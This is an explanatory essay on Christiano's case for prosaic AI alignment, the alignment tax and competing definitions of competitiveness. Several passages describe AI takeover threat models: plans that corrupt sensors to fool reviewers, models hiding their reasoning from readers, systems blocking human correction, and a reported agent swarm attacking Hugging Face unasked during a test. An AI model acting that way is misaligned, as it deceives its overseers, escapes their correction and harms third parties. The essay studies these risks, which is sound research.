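Christiano asked what would happen if prosaic AGI arrived tomorrow. Engineers could already write code that might learn to act with superhuman competence, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment. Somebody could use it to run a company that maximised profit. The company might undercut any human firm, but it might also influence governments and extort or manipulate people. Its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its computers and its reward signal, and nobody knew how to write code for a system that would represent their interests. The alignment proposals of the time were research projects of unpredictable length, and the danger would last until somebody completed one.

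The alignment proposals of 2016 hardly depended on details such as the finished system's architecture. Paul Christiano therefore thought that having the system might make researchers several times more efficient, but he did not expect it to take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

Christiano also put a limit on how much the missing details could matter. In the worst case, every possible design needs a completely different approach to safety, and all work on the wrong design is wasted. A researcher can still bet on the likeliest design, which has probability p. Each hour of work then has a chance p of being useful, while an hour's work by someone who knew the right design would always be useful. The speed-up from knowing in advance is therefore at most

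1 / p

If three designs are equally likely, the factor is at most 3, and if one design has a 70% chance, it is about 1.4. Christiano guessed that someone asked in 1990 what prosaic AGI would look like could have given roughly the right answer a probability of 20–40%. If that was the answer they thought most likely, the factor for not knowing the details would have been 2.5 to 5.

A reader of the post, imagining a field that divides its effort in proportion to each design's probability, thought the formula should use the probability of the *least* likely design. If three designs have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the third turns out to be right, only a fifth of the field's work was useful, and knowing in advance would have made the useful work five times as large. Christiano answered that he meant the first extra unit of effort, which one would spend on the most likely design, and he agreed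 that an unlucky researcher could lose far more than the formula suggests. The reader accepted this for a single person, but pointed out that a group would work on several of the more likely approaches to reduce its risk.

Whether a group should divide its effort in proportion to each design's probability depends on how quickly extra effort becomes less valuable. If twice the effort always did twice the good, all of it should go to the most likely design. In the example, that work would have a 50% chance of being useful, while under a proportional split the useful share would average 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. But the first few people to study a neglected design usually learn more than the hundredth person to join a popular one. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of effort, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the proportional split is best.

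If a field divides its effort this way, knowing the right design would multiply its useful work by 2, 3.3 or 5, depending on the design. The expected multiplier is 3, while Christiano's formula gives 2. His bound is somewhat too optimistic for a field that hedges, but a factor of 3 is still a poor reason to wait for years.

The bound is much weaker if the right design is one nobody has thought of, since nobody can bet on it. Someone who gave prosaic AI a 10% chance and had no better candidate would have to accept that knowing the design in advance could be worth a factor of 10. The bound also covers only the value of information. Researchers could also experiment on a powerful AI, and some who favour practical machine-learning work on safety expect much of that work to become far easier once such systems exist. One of them guessed that a huge amount of it, done very well then, could cut the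 risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. A critic replied that such a large reduction was implausible because the methods would tend to fail together. If the guess is right, the best early work may be to prepare experiments for later.

### Giving more weight to early arrival

Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment research matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later. He reasoned that research has diminishing returns, so an extra hour adds little if AI comes late and many other people have worked on the problem by then. Prosaic AI is also more likely if AI comes soon, because there is less time for anyone to discover a fundamentally different method.

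An invented example shows how these two points combine. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI comes soon. The chance that it is prosaic is 50% if it comes soon and 10% if it comes later. Suppose also that alignment work matters ten times as much if AI comes soon.

| Scenario | Probability | Value of an hour's work | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon, prosaic | 10% | 10 | 1.00 |
| Soon, not prosaic | 10% | 10 | 1.00 |
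| Later, prosaic | 8% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Later, not prosaic | 72% | 1 | 0.72 |

The chance of prosaic AI is 10% + 8% = 18%, but the prosaic scenarios account for 1.08 of the 2.80 total in the last column, or about 39% of the weight. So a person who thinks prosaic AI is fairly unlikely can still have good reason to give it a large share of their attention.

The result depends heavily on the factor of ten, which Christiano took from simple rules of thumb. With a factor of 3, the prosaic share falls to 27%, and with a factor of 1 it is the original 18%. A factor of 100 raises it only to about 48%. In this example the share cannot exceed 50%, because that is the chance of prosaic AI if AI comes soon. Anyone persuaded by recent progress that an early AI would almost certainly be prosaic would raise that probability, which would change the result much more than a larger factor would.

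Besides diminishing returns, the time research takes to produce usable methods matters. If AI comes very soon, an hour spent on a ten-year project may be worth nothing. This makes the case for focusing on early arrival weaker than Christiano's factor suggests, and it favours projects that can finish quickly.

A 39% probability of prosaic AI could still justify making it the largest focus of alignment research. The other 61% is spread across designs that may have little in common, some of which nobody can yet describe, so there may be no single alternative to focus on instead.

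### The value of finding out that it can't be done

MIRI's researchers thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano thought nobody should be confident of this, because showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible way of solving it. He considered the existing arguments far from that standard. Even if the problem was infeasible, he expected people who worked on it to gain a much better understanding of why.

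Christiano thought AI researchers probably wouldn't take a different approach to AI seriously, or begin serious talks about the coordination they would need, without strong evidence that aligning prosaic AI was infeasible.

In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that much would depend on what people learned. They might discover that no method is perfectly scalable, meaning able to turn an arbitrarily sophisticated AI into an equally sophisticated aligned one. He did not think this would necessarily be damning, since a method might still work in almost every case. The worst discovery would be that any AI built by extending existing techniques would definitely kill everyone. Even then he would have been less pessimistic than MIRI, because people might choose not to build it.

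The strength of the evidence would matter too. Most people do not want to build unaligned AI, so a clear argument that current methods would inevitably produce it could change their behaviour. Christiano distinguished a strong argument that trial and error could not work from a mere suspicion that it might fail. He said he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if the problem was insoluble and nobody could ever explain this better than MIRI already had.

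Christiano had some reason to hope for a clear answer, because in his experience most cleanly stated problems about algorithms can either be proved impossible or solved within a hundred years, often much sooner. He admitted that messier problems can just take a lot of work. Prosaic alignment seems messy, since nobody has precisely defined "trying to do what a person wants". Research on it could therefore produce many failed methods and no proof of impossibility. A company eager to continue could then blame each failure on the particular method, so the value of a negative result depends on researchers explaining why their attempts failed.

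Discovering that alignment is very easy would also be useful. Christiano thought researchers should then be able to solve it quickly, or at least find a candidate solution, and move on to other problems.

### What current systems can teach

Christiano also expected lessons from prosaic AI to apply to any other design that shared some of its techniques. He thought a concrete model researchers already had was one of the best things to work with, even for someone sure that at least one qualitative change was still to come.

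How much alignment research carries over from current systems to a future one depends on how much their designs have in common. Astral Codex Ten arranges the advances behind modern language models as an evolutionary tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to reasoning models in 2024. If a future system branched off after 2017, it would still be a transformer, and researchers could probably adapt their methods for examining transformers' internals. If it branched off soon after 2010, they might need new methods for examining its internals, but they could still use what they had learned about how gradient descent responds to a faulty reward.

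Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, challenged this premise in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). He was answering people who had become less worried about AI takeover after studying language models and finding no sign that they secretly plotted against their developers. Ruthenis accepted their findings but argued that the original worry was about systems that can model the world, plan how to change it, and hide their plans, and that the only known examples of these are humans and some groups of humans. He took the absence of plotting as evidence that language models would not become generally intelligent, but not as evidence that a general intelligence would be safe. He argued that studying language models would reveal as little about general intelligence as studying the hand-written computer opponents in a 2000s shooting game would have revealed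 about language models.

Ruthenis argued that language models are safe for the same reason that they are limited. Developers could make them a thousand times larger without creating an agent that tried to end the world, but the larger models would not invent whole new sciences either. AI companies want a system that can, so they would eventually remove the limitation. He imagined a researcher who has correctly concluded that current models are safe and then finds a small architectural change that makes them more capable. The researcher builds a much larger version without noticing that the change has invalidated the argument for safety. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis still expected that no known line of progress would be enough to reach AGI, though he did not fully commit to that view.

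One reply called his conclusion "pretty overstated". The commenter agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is not much evidence about more powerful systems, but thought careful experiments could provide significant data. Researchers can deliberately train a model to have a dangerous trait, creating a "model organism", and then test which methods detect or remove that trait.

The same commenter suggested that AI agents might become very powerful while doing their important planning in writing. A language model produces each fragment of text in a single pass through its network. If one pass is too weak for complicated planning, the model has to write its plans down, and people can read them. The commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI able to automate research would be limited in this way. Another put the chance much higher, because developers like networks they can train in parallel,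 which can do only limited work in each pass. A third reader wanted this to be true but expected training to undermine it, since rewards can teach a model to conceal its reasons. Developers were also already working on architectures that do not need written reasoning. What researchers learn by reading a model's reasoning may therefore apply only to a passing stage of AI.

In response, Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been accurate. He still held that the computation inside current networks might not capture the core of how a general intelligence would think, but he agreed that current training provides some data on how rewards and gradient descent shape a system. The second concession leaves much of Christiano's premise intact, since an approach that treats the AI as a black box relies mainly on knowledge of training. Ruthenis's argument is a stronger objection to the inference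 that future systems will not scheme because current ones do not, which Christiano's case for prioritizing prosaic AI never used.

Another commenter rejected a sharp line between general intelligence and everything else, and proposed asking how strongly a system must pursue its own goals to reach each level of ability. Language models might have turned out as wilful as chimpanzees, summarising novels only when this served their own ends. Because they are far easier to direct than that, the commenter treated them as evidence that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goals, with a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2. A ratio of 2 would raise a 50% belief to 67%. Ruthenis compared this reasoning to that of a tribe that adopts a puppy from a powerful civilisation nearby, finds it loyal, and concludes that the civilisation's rulers must be kind too.

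Another critic objected to arguing by analogy unless both cases share a mechanism that produces the outcome. Experiments on training meet this standard well if developers train future systems in a similar way. A friendly chatbot is much weaker evidence, because its friendliness may depend on its limited abilities. Humans are also a doubtful guide, because they are generally intelligent but came about by a different process. Ruthenis accepted that both sides were generalising from cases that might not be relevant.

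Ruthenis also had a hunch in 2023 that turning language models into capable agents would take so much computation that a new architecture would reach general intelligence first. He based this partly on the failures of AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model set itself tasks. METR has since measured agents on software tasks, including some that take people many hours, and the results count against the hunch. They do not show that these agents think the way he expects a general intelligence to. But today's systems are much closer to the ones he was worried about, so experiments on them should be more informative than they were when he wrote.

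### Laboratories' planning assumptions

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), explicitly assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. The paper uses "current paradigm" to mean methods that scale up computation and data, use learning and search to turn them into abilities, and depend on better algorithms to use them efficiently. It also includes the tools and software that developers connect to a model.

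They give two reasons besides the paradigm's record. They think it is impossible to plan effectively without some basic model of how people will build AI, and that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach that developers could adopt at short notice, and they focus on methods that are easy to add to current training. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready. Christiano reasons similarly about what people can work on now and what matters if AI comes soon.

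The assumption determines much of Shah and colleagues' research. If AI systems continue to learn from feedback, somebody has to judge their actions accurately, even when the systems are more capable than the judges. The researchers therefore work on "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI. This takes a lot of resources and covers only the situations that come up in training, so they also look for training cases that make a model fail, and use lightweight monitors that send only the most suspicious behaviour for full review.

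Christiano wanted a method that would work for arbitrarily powerful AI, but Shah and colleagues say theirs does not have to. They plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They postpone work on superintelligence and on the danger that an AI's goals might drift as it forms new concepts. They expect abilities to grow fairly smoothly as computation and research effort increase, so people will see new dangers coming. They also think safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a dangerous ability will arise.

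This last point is in some tension with Christiano's view that knowing the details in advance would help only so much. The two are compatible if his view applies to systems people can already describe and DeepMind's postponement applies to the rest. Postponement becomes riskier if AI begins to automate AI research, because dangers may then arrive soon after their first signs. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research as well.

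In *45*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan (2025) asked Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's authors, what would make the assumption false. Albanie said it would still hold if developers gave up transformers or used evolutionary search, but not if they uploaded human brains, because learning would no longer be central to how the system gained its abilities. Filan noted that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research. The same tradeoff applies to Christiano's definition of prosaic AI.

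Filan and Albanie also discussed an ideal reasoner that tracks probabilities and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Albanie thought DeepMind would have to revise its approach heavily for such a system. Filan pointed out that the system could be uncertain about its reward, in which case amplified oversight could supply evidence about it. Albanie agreed this was possible. A method developed for today's networks might therefore remain useful for a system that works quite differently, though nobody has tested this.

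One way the assumption could be wrong, according to Shah and colleagues, is that current methods stop making progress. Much of their research would then lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also disappear. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* adds that this would badly damage the reputations of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have promoted language models as the route to AGI. Safety researchers associated with that prediction might then find it harder to get a hearing when a new method appeared.

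A new paradigm could instead replace the current one, and DeepMind would then have to fundamentally reconsider its approach. Shah and colleagues think this unlikely in the near future, because the current paradigm has most of the expertise and investment and they see no mature rival. Filan suggested Laplace's rule of succession as a crude check. If the current paradigm has lasted 12 years, the rule gives about a 28% chance that another will replace it within the next 5. More specific evidence could justify a much lower figure, but even a 10% chance would be a good reason to fund some work that does not depend on current methods. Albanie said that DeepMind's portfolio has some diversity and that the company would very probably revise its plan within five years.

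Shah and colleagues consider Anthropic's 2023 account of its approach the closest to their own. They say OpenAI focuses on automating alignment research, which they themselves see as a way to speed up the work rather than its main aim. OpenAI's strategy depends even more on current methods, since these would have to produce the automated researcher as well as the systems it studies.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar choice. It distinguishes evolutions of the current paradigm, which large research communities already study with frontier-scale models, from paradigm shifts such as completely new architectures, and concentrates on evolutions because shifts are hard to predict. The evolutions it discusses include AI that keeps learning without forgetting, which Byrnes expects to defeat most current safety techniques. A laboratory could therefore believe it was still working within the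 paradigm after some of its safety arguments had stopped applying.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats whether current progress will continue and whether it will lead to AGI as separate questions. If progress continues, DeepMind can justify preparing for more powerful versions of today's systems. If that progress does not lead to AGI, the danger Ruthenis described remains, because developers may change the method gradually without rechecking the case for safety. Albanie told Filan that writing the assumptions down had helped him ask when the team would have to abandon them. To guard against gradual change, developers would have to ask this again each time they changed the architecture or the training method.

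## What it means for a safe design to be competitive

### The unaligned benchmark

A safe design can be competitive only in comparison with another design. Christiano's method was to take a concrete algorithm that somebody might build, work out how it could cause trouble, and look for a safer variant that performed nearly as well. The original algorithm is the unaligned benchmark. He thought that the further aligned AI fell short of this benchmark, the more pressure everyone would face to give up on alignment and accept the risk.

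One of the benchmarks he kept in mind, which he described in March 2018, is a system that learns to predict its surroundings and searches through possible plans before it acts. Its engineers train several networks in parallel:

1. A generative model learns to predict what the system will observe next, given its past actions and observations.
2. A reward model learns to predict how people would score a sequence of actions and predicted observations. The engineers ask people to score the sequences that look most promising to the system.
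3. A policy learns to suggest actions, and a value function learns to estimate how well a situation will turn out. Both learn by roughly the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

To choose an action, the system tries the policy's suggestions inside the generative model, then tries further actions from each predicted result, building a tree of possible futures. It mostly explores the branches that the reward model and the value function rate highly, and takes the best first step it has found. The engineers train the policy to suggest that step immediately next time, and the value function to predict the search's estimate. Each search therefore starts from better guesses than the last. Christiano thought that such a system, with very powerful networks, could plausibly outcompete humans decisively.

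He also thought it was unsafe, because its objective is to produce sequences that look good to people. The people scoring a plan could try to check whether humans stay in control, but they can see only whether humans appear to. They could try to judge whether the outcome is good, but that means evaluating a whole future world. A powerful search would also produce plans that control what reaches the sensors, since this is often easier than improving the world. For example, a plan might help an outside attacker corrupt a sensor through steps that no reviewer would recognise as an attack.

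Inner misalignment would remain a danger even with a better objective. The reward model might also give high scores to terrible situations that never came up in training. People could correct these scores once they saw them, unless the system had already gained enough control to prevent the correction.

A safe variant has to remove these failures and keep most of what makes the system powerful, including its ability to find long plans that no human would have thought of. Christiano hoped to do this with iterated amplification, which would give the system a better-informed judge.

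Whether a safe design counts as competitive depends heavily on what it is compared with. A language model fresh from pretraining is a weak benchmark, because it is not trained to help its user and few customers would want it. A better benchmark is the best system that a less careful developer would build from that model. Comparing one safe design with another is also misleading. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using language models purely as predictors, and consider whether this would require tools for inspecting a network's internals. They argue that every other safe approach would need the same tools, so theirs would be no less competitive than the others. That may be true, but a developer who ignores safety would not need the tools.

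### The alignment tax

The gap between a safe design and its benchmark is called the alignment tax. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Yudkowsky came up with the idea and Christiano popularised the term. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With "No Tax", aligning a system does not reduce its performance, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all of its performance.

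Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to lower it, either by making existing algorithms easier to align or by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align. The other is to get developers to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them reach an agreement. Lowering the tax also makes it easier to accept, since developers will agree to a small sacrifice more readily than to a large one.

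Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested a way to measure lost performance in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If the unaligned model needs computation C₀ to reach a certain standard on a task, and the aligned model needs C₁ to reach the same standard, then

tax = (C₁ − C₀) / C₀

An aligned model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. A model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest writes 1.3 answers per task on average, so its tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts all four answers instead of the three extra ones.) Alignment training sometimes makes a model better at its work, in which case the tax is negative.

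Measuring the tax in extra computation is useful because developers can convert computation into money. But the measure works only where extra computation lets the aligned model match the unaligned one. If the aligned model refuses a task, or can't do it however many times it tries, the loss can't be expressed as a percentage of extra computation.

### Performance, cost and date

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes three ways in which a system can keep up with its rivals. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it costs about as little to build and run, and date-competitive if people can create it sooner than its rivals or not much later. Separating the three is useful because their importance can vary between developers. A six-month delay, for example, might ruin one developer and hardly matter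 to another.

Uploading, the idea of copying the brains of trusted people into computers, shows how a plan can fail only because it would be ready too late. The uploads might be safe and capable, but a classic criticism is that someone will probably build AI modelled on the brain before anyone can copy a brain.

Kokotajlo illustrated the distinction with three possible futures, without claiming they were the likeliest. In "FOOM", an AI at one laboratory reaches a level where it improves extremely quickly while its costs fall sharply, and whoever controls it gains decisive power over everyone else. Date matters most in this future, so a project whose system would be twice as capable at half the price still loses if it needs 100 days longer.

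In "Gradual Economic Takeover", the economy speeds up over several decades and billions of AI agents come to dominate it, but nobody holds most of the power. The most popular designs shape the future. They are popular because they perform well at low cost, and it mostly doesn't matter which design came first.

"Final Conflict" starts from a similar economy, but powerful factions spend almost a decade competing for control through propaganda, shifting alliances and mostly cold warfare. A poorer faction with a better strategy can beat a richer one, so the quality of a faction's AI advisers matters much more than their price.

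A safe design can therefore be competitive in one of these futures and not in another. One proposal is to make an AI avoid large impacts on the world. Kokotajlo guessed that this would be cheap, fairly quick to develop, and good enough for a gradual takeover. In the Final Conflict it would be nearly useless, because a world leader's adviser has to make an impact. He expected that training AI to have human values would take longer to get right, which would be acceptable in a gradual takeover but could be fatal in FOOM.

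Kokotajlo had been puzzling over a more general worry that if aligned AIs have to compete with unaligned ones, at least one unaligned AI will be willing to act unethically, which should give it an advantage. Intense competition on cost and performance makes this worse, especially if it lasts long enough for small advantages to add up. A very fast race leaves little time for that, but also little time to align anything, so Kokotajlo concluded that moderate competition on date might be best. He also thought the gains from sacrificing what people value might be small, in which case only extremely intense competition would be a problem.

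Soon afterwards he wondered whether he should have defined date-competitiveness by when people *do* build a system rather than when they *can*. If there are only a few major projects and all of them are responsible, they may wait for a safer design instead of building an unsafe one.

### Training and performance

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into two parts. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing all of that lead. It is performance-competitive if, assuming everything worked, the resulting system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

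Hubinger designed the pair for systems built by machine learning, and he liked that it mirrors the distinction between inner and outer alignment. The pair also helps researchers see what to fix. If the finished system would not be useful enough, they need a more ambitious objective, and if they cannot build it at a reasonable cost, they need a better training process. Kokotajlo's categories also apply to plans that don't involve training a network, such as uploading.

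The two schemes, and the three taxes in Leike's essay, mostly overlap:

| Shortfall compared with the benchmark | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a successful version is less capable | Performance | Performance | Performance |
| Training needs more computation or data | Cost | Training | Development |
| The system is ready later | Date | Training | Time to deployment |
| Each answer costs more to produce | Cost | Performance | Performance |
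| Training fails to produce the intended system, and the result works badly | Performance | Training | Performance |

The schemes differ in the last two rows. Kokotajlo pointed out that a system might be capable in theory but fail in practice because training gave it the wrong goal. He would call it uncompetitive in performance, whereas Hubinger would locate the problem in training, because his test of performance assumes that the proposal succeeded.

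Hubinger's two kinds of competitiveness don't obviously cover running costs, but when he discusses particular proposals, he treats work that would be too expensive to do as a limit on performance. Kokotajlo expected running costs to matter much less for control of the future than the cost of creating a system. This is less convincing now that developers improve models' answers by having them reason at length, which makes each answer more expensive.

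Christiano objected to separating performance from cost, because people can usually trade one for the other continuously. He preferred to call a system "competitive with X% overhead". Even with nuclear weapons, he noted, one could ask how much more an equally destructive bombing campaign would cost with ordinary explosives. He thought measuring overhead worked best for small differences. Seventy successive improvements of 10% multiply to a factor of almost 800, and it is hard to picture what the old technology would look like with 800 times the spending, so it makes more sense to count the improvements.

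Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate would depend on the situation. He imagined that doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in the gradual takeover, or to a hundredth in the Final Conflict. At those rates, a safe design half as capable as its rival would have to sell for a quarter of the rival's price to compete in the first case, and a hundredth in the second. No single percentage describes this design, so he recommended reporting cost and capability separately.

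Christiano's single figure is convenient and probably accurate enough for a well-defined market, and it also makes a clear target. He wanted to keep the overhead of iterated amplification to about 10%, which seemed possible if people or their AI assistants had to score only a minority of the AI's attempts. For instance, if scoring an attempt takes five times as many resources as making it, developers can score one attempt in fifty and stay within 10%. In 2020 he did not think the best existing version of the method met this target.

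### Three standards

Researchers also disagree about how small the shortfall has to be. They use "competitive" for at least three different standards, and a design may meet one and fail another.

The strictest standard is to match the best rival. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano wanted safe AI that was just as efficient and capable as the best AI people could build by any means. Developers would not need extra engineering for each new use or much more data and computation, and they could use any technique they liked. He expressed the aim more precisely as a limit. If C is the total spent on AI and A is the part of it spent on alignment research and extra running costs, he would count a strategy as a success if, as AI becomes more powerful,

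A / C → 0

The amount spent on alignment can keep rising, as long as it rises more slowly than the total. If it were the square root of the total, for example, alignment would take 10 units of a budget of 100 (10%) and 100 units of a budget of 10,000 (1%).

Judging a design by its overhead in the limit can give odd results. A design with an overhead that starts at 80% and falls slowly towards zero would pass, even if the overhead were too high in the years when the design was most needed, while a constant overhead of 2% would fail, though few developers would mind it. Leike found that most of the cost of aligning a language model did not depend on its size, as Christiano wanted. But Leike also expected the existing techniques to stop working on more capable models, and developers would then have to pay for new ones.

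Christiano set such a strict standard because researchers can easily tell when a method is plausibly competitive, but if it falls short, they can hardly tell by how much. A safety method that forbids a certain way of training AI will obviously make the AI less competitive, and researchers may be tempted to assume that the disadvantage will be tolerable. Christiano admitted that the standard might be impossible to meet, but he did not yet see any fundamental obstacle.

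In 2020, Hubinger defined training competitiveness by a more forgiving standard, under which a safe design can delay the leading developer by no more than its lead over competitors. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues renamed it "implementation competitiveness" and compared a proposal's difficulty with that of competing alternatives, without mentioning a lead. This makes the test considerably harder to pass. If a company is nine months ahead and a safe design delays it by six, the design passes the 2020 test, but many people would say it fails the 2023 one.

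A company can also use up its lead. In this example, three months of the lead remain after the first safe system, so the same delay on the next one would put the company behind unless its rivals had also adopted the safe design. Christiano thought early developers would probably not have much of a lead, because he expected them to build their systems in a world that already contained many AIs that were almost as good.

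The third standard is to be good enough for one decisive task. MIRI's pivotal act is an example, but Leike had a less dramatic task in mind, automating alignment research. He thought even a 10% loss of performance might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another model. An AI that does alignment research has no customers to lose, so a system that needed 10 or even 100 times as much computation might be acceptable.

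Leike considered two cases. In one, each new generation of AI requires a fixed amount of alignment work. Suppose this would cost 1% as much as developing the new system if there were no tax. With a tax of 1,000%, it costs

1% × (1 + 10) = 11%

of the development cost, which a company could afford. At 100 times the original cost, alignment work would cost as much as developing the system. Leike warned that this calculation holds only if the performance tax on each new generation is not much higher than the tax on the one before, because otherwise the taxes would compound. In the other case, researchers need to discover only one solution that works for AI of any power. The percentage then hardly matters, as long as humanity can raise enough money to pay for the discovery before it is too late.

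Even under this standard, people would have to slow or pause AI progress if alignment research could not keep up, and Leike expected this to be very hard to coordinate. The standard also works only if the decisive task exists and a limited AI can do it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* states that last assumption explicitly. Its main safety rule is that the model should predict only what humans would do, not what another AI would do. This limits the model to work that highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, which Hubinger and colleagues suggest is five years. The proposal therefore stops working for sufficiently powerful AI. They hope that the first transformative language models will fall below this limit and that people can use them to align the models that exceed it.

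Below the limit, they expect their predictors to compete well with AI agents, because a model that predicts human planners can plan. They concede that an agent might manage its own computation better, and that a predictor may waste computation on details such as which synonym a writer would choose. The limit makes the approach fail Christiano's standard, but it doesn't matter by Leike's if the decisive work gets done in time.

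### Four test cases

A safe design might require a human to understand an AI's every action before approving it. In Christiano's example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics its overseer can't follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

Part of the loss is the cost of reviewers. If an agent takes 1,000 steps a day and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take about 83 hours, which is a full day's work for more than ten people. A company could hire them, but if none of them can understand the accelerator, hiring more will not help, so the arrangement also loses performance that more money cannot easily restore. It clearly fails to match the best rival. It might still be good enough for a decisive task that involves only a few choices, or one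 where people need to understand the result anyway.

Hubinger considers "STEM AI", a system that developers would train only on abstract science and engineering problems. They would inspect its internals to make sure it models nothing else. Without a detailed model of human behaviour, it should be much less able to deceive people. But it could not negotiate, manage a company or do most other work that involves people, so it would not match a general system.

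How much that matters depends on what people want from AI. Hubinger thinks the benefits from solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. The resulting power might even give whoever holds it time to align more general systems. But if what people most need is alignment research, STEM AI can't think about humans, so it can't help work out how to align an AI with them. It might even make the situation worse by producing technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align.

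An AI with no model of humans could also be expensive to train. Hubinger left open how well machine learning would do on technical problems compared with other fields. Language models now learn much of their science from text written by people, and people appear throughout that text. A developer who wanted to keep knowledge of humans out of an AI would have to give up most of this text, while a rival building an unsafe AI could use all of it.

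Developers could also use an AI only as a source of knowledge. In one version, which Hubinger calls "microscope AI", they train a network to predict some body of data, check that it isn't pursuing goals, and study its internals to find out what it has learned. People then use that knowledge to make better decisions themselves. The training should be competitive, because developers already know how to train powerful predictors. The effort needed to extract the knowledge is much less certain, and depends on how good the tools for examining networks become.

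Microscope AI could not control a robot's fingers or make millions of small decisions that are each worth too little to justify hiring a person. It would do better in work where a few decisions matter a great deal, such as running a company or planning AI research. Keeping a human in charge adds little to the cost of such decisions, and Hubinger suggests that some customers might pay extra to deal with a human because they find humans easier to negotiate with. Microscope AI would still be less competitive than an agent that outperformed the best-informed humans.

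In a related proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the research organisation LawZero presents informal and formal arguments for the accuracy and safety of an AI that makes predictions. Accuracy alone would not make such a system competitive with an agent, because somebody would still need time and skill to act on the predictions.

The last case is to build nothing. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano gives the example of making a spreadsheet instead of an AI, which easily avoids building anything unsafe. A spreadsheet costs very little and is available today, so it is perfectly competitive on cost and date. But it can't do the work, so the tax is close to the maximum. Hubinger considers doing nothing just as unacceptable as building something unsafe, because it leaves the risk unchanged. One developer stopping does not stop the others, so the benchmark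 is still the best system that one of them will build. If everyone stopped, there would be no unsafe rival to match, but Hubinger treats a global agreement to stop as a separate way of reducing the risk and leaves it out of his comparison.

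## Why a safe design is asked to be competitive

A developer that pays the alignment tax protects the world only from its own AI. A rival that refuses to pay may build a system that is both more dangerous and more successful. The argument that a safe design has to be competitive rests on four premises:

1. Several actors can build powerful AI.
2. Those who build it unsafely gain an advantage over those who build it safely.
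3. Some of them will take the advantage.
4. A few of them are enough to cause a catastrophe.

If all four premises are true, a safe design with a high tax will not prevent a catastrophe, even if it works perfectly for everyone who adopts it. Christiano hoped to make the second premise false by lowering the tax. Laws and agreements are meant to make the third false by requiring every developer to accept the tax.

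### How a few defectors could overtake the rest

Christiano's example was a profit-maximising company run by an AI, which he called a decentralised autonomous organisation. He expected such companies to benefit people as long as courts and governments could control them, even if they reinvested everything they earned. The danger comes when they grow much more powerful than their owners and the police. People could agree to handicap their AI systems or to stop them acting on their own. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and some people might break it because they preferred a world run by AI. Christiano thought even a few defectors might rapidly overtake the majority.

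How quickly defectors gain ground depends on the size of their advantage. Suppose cautious people own 99% of the world's resources and double them every year, while defectors own the other 1%. If the defectors double theirs every six months, they catch up in about 6.6 years. If their growth rate is only 10% higher, they need about 66 years. In this example, a low tax does not stop the defectors, but it gives everyone else decades to respond. The calculation leaves out anything the majority might do to stop them.

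One developer's mistake can affect people who had no part in it. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, though nobody had asked them to. The attack did little economic harm, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of a competing company.

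Christiano compared powerful AI to nuclear weapons and guessed that the world could probably manage a situation in which everyone had to hold back, though with a significant risk of failure. The risk would be higher if AI improved surprisingly fast, if many separate groups were developing it, or if international politics were tense.

He told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. He meant more than an arms race between states. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious person could ignore the race and develop AI slowly on their own land. But most resources are still unclaimed, and a country ten years ahead in technology would probably reach space first and claim more of them.

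He qualified this by guessing that without competition the problem might be about a third as large. Most people want to be richer next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even if they had no competitors. The guess is rough, but it implies that perfect coordination between rivals would leave a substantial part of the problem unsolved.

Opting out later could be harder. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that people who distrust their AI systems may have no comparably efficient alternative. He imagined a world with 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems of human ability. If people there discovered that things were going badly, the AI systems might be able to stop them from changing course.

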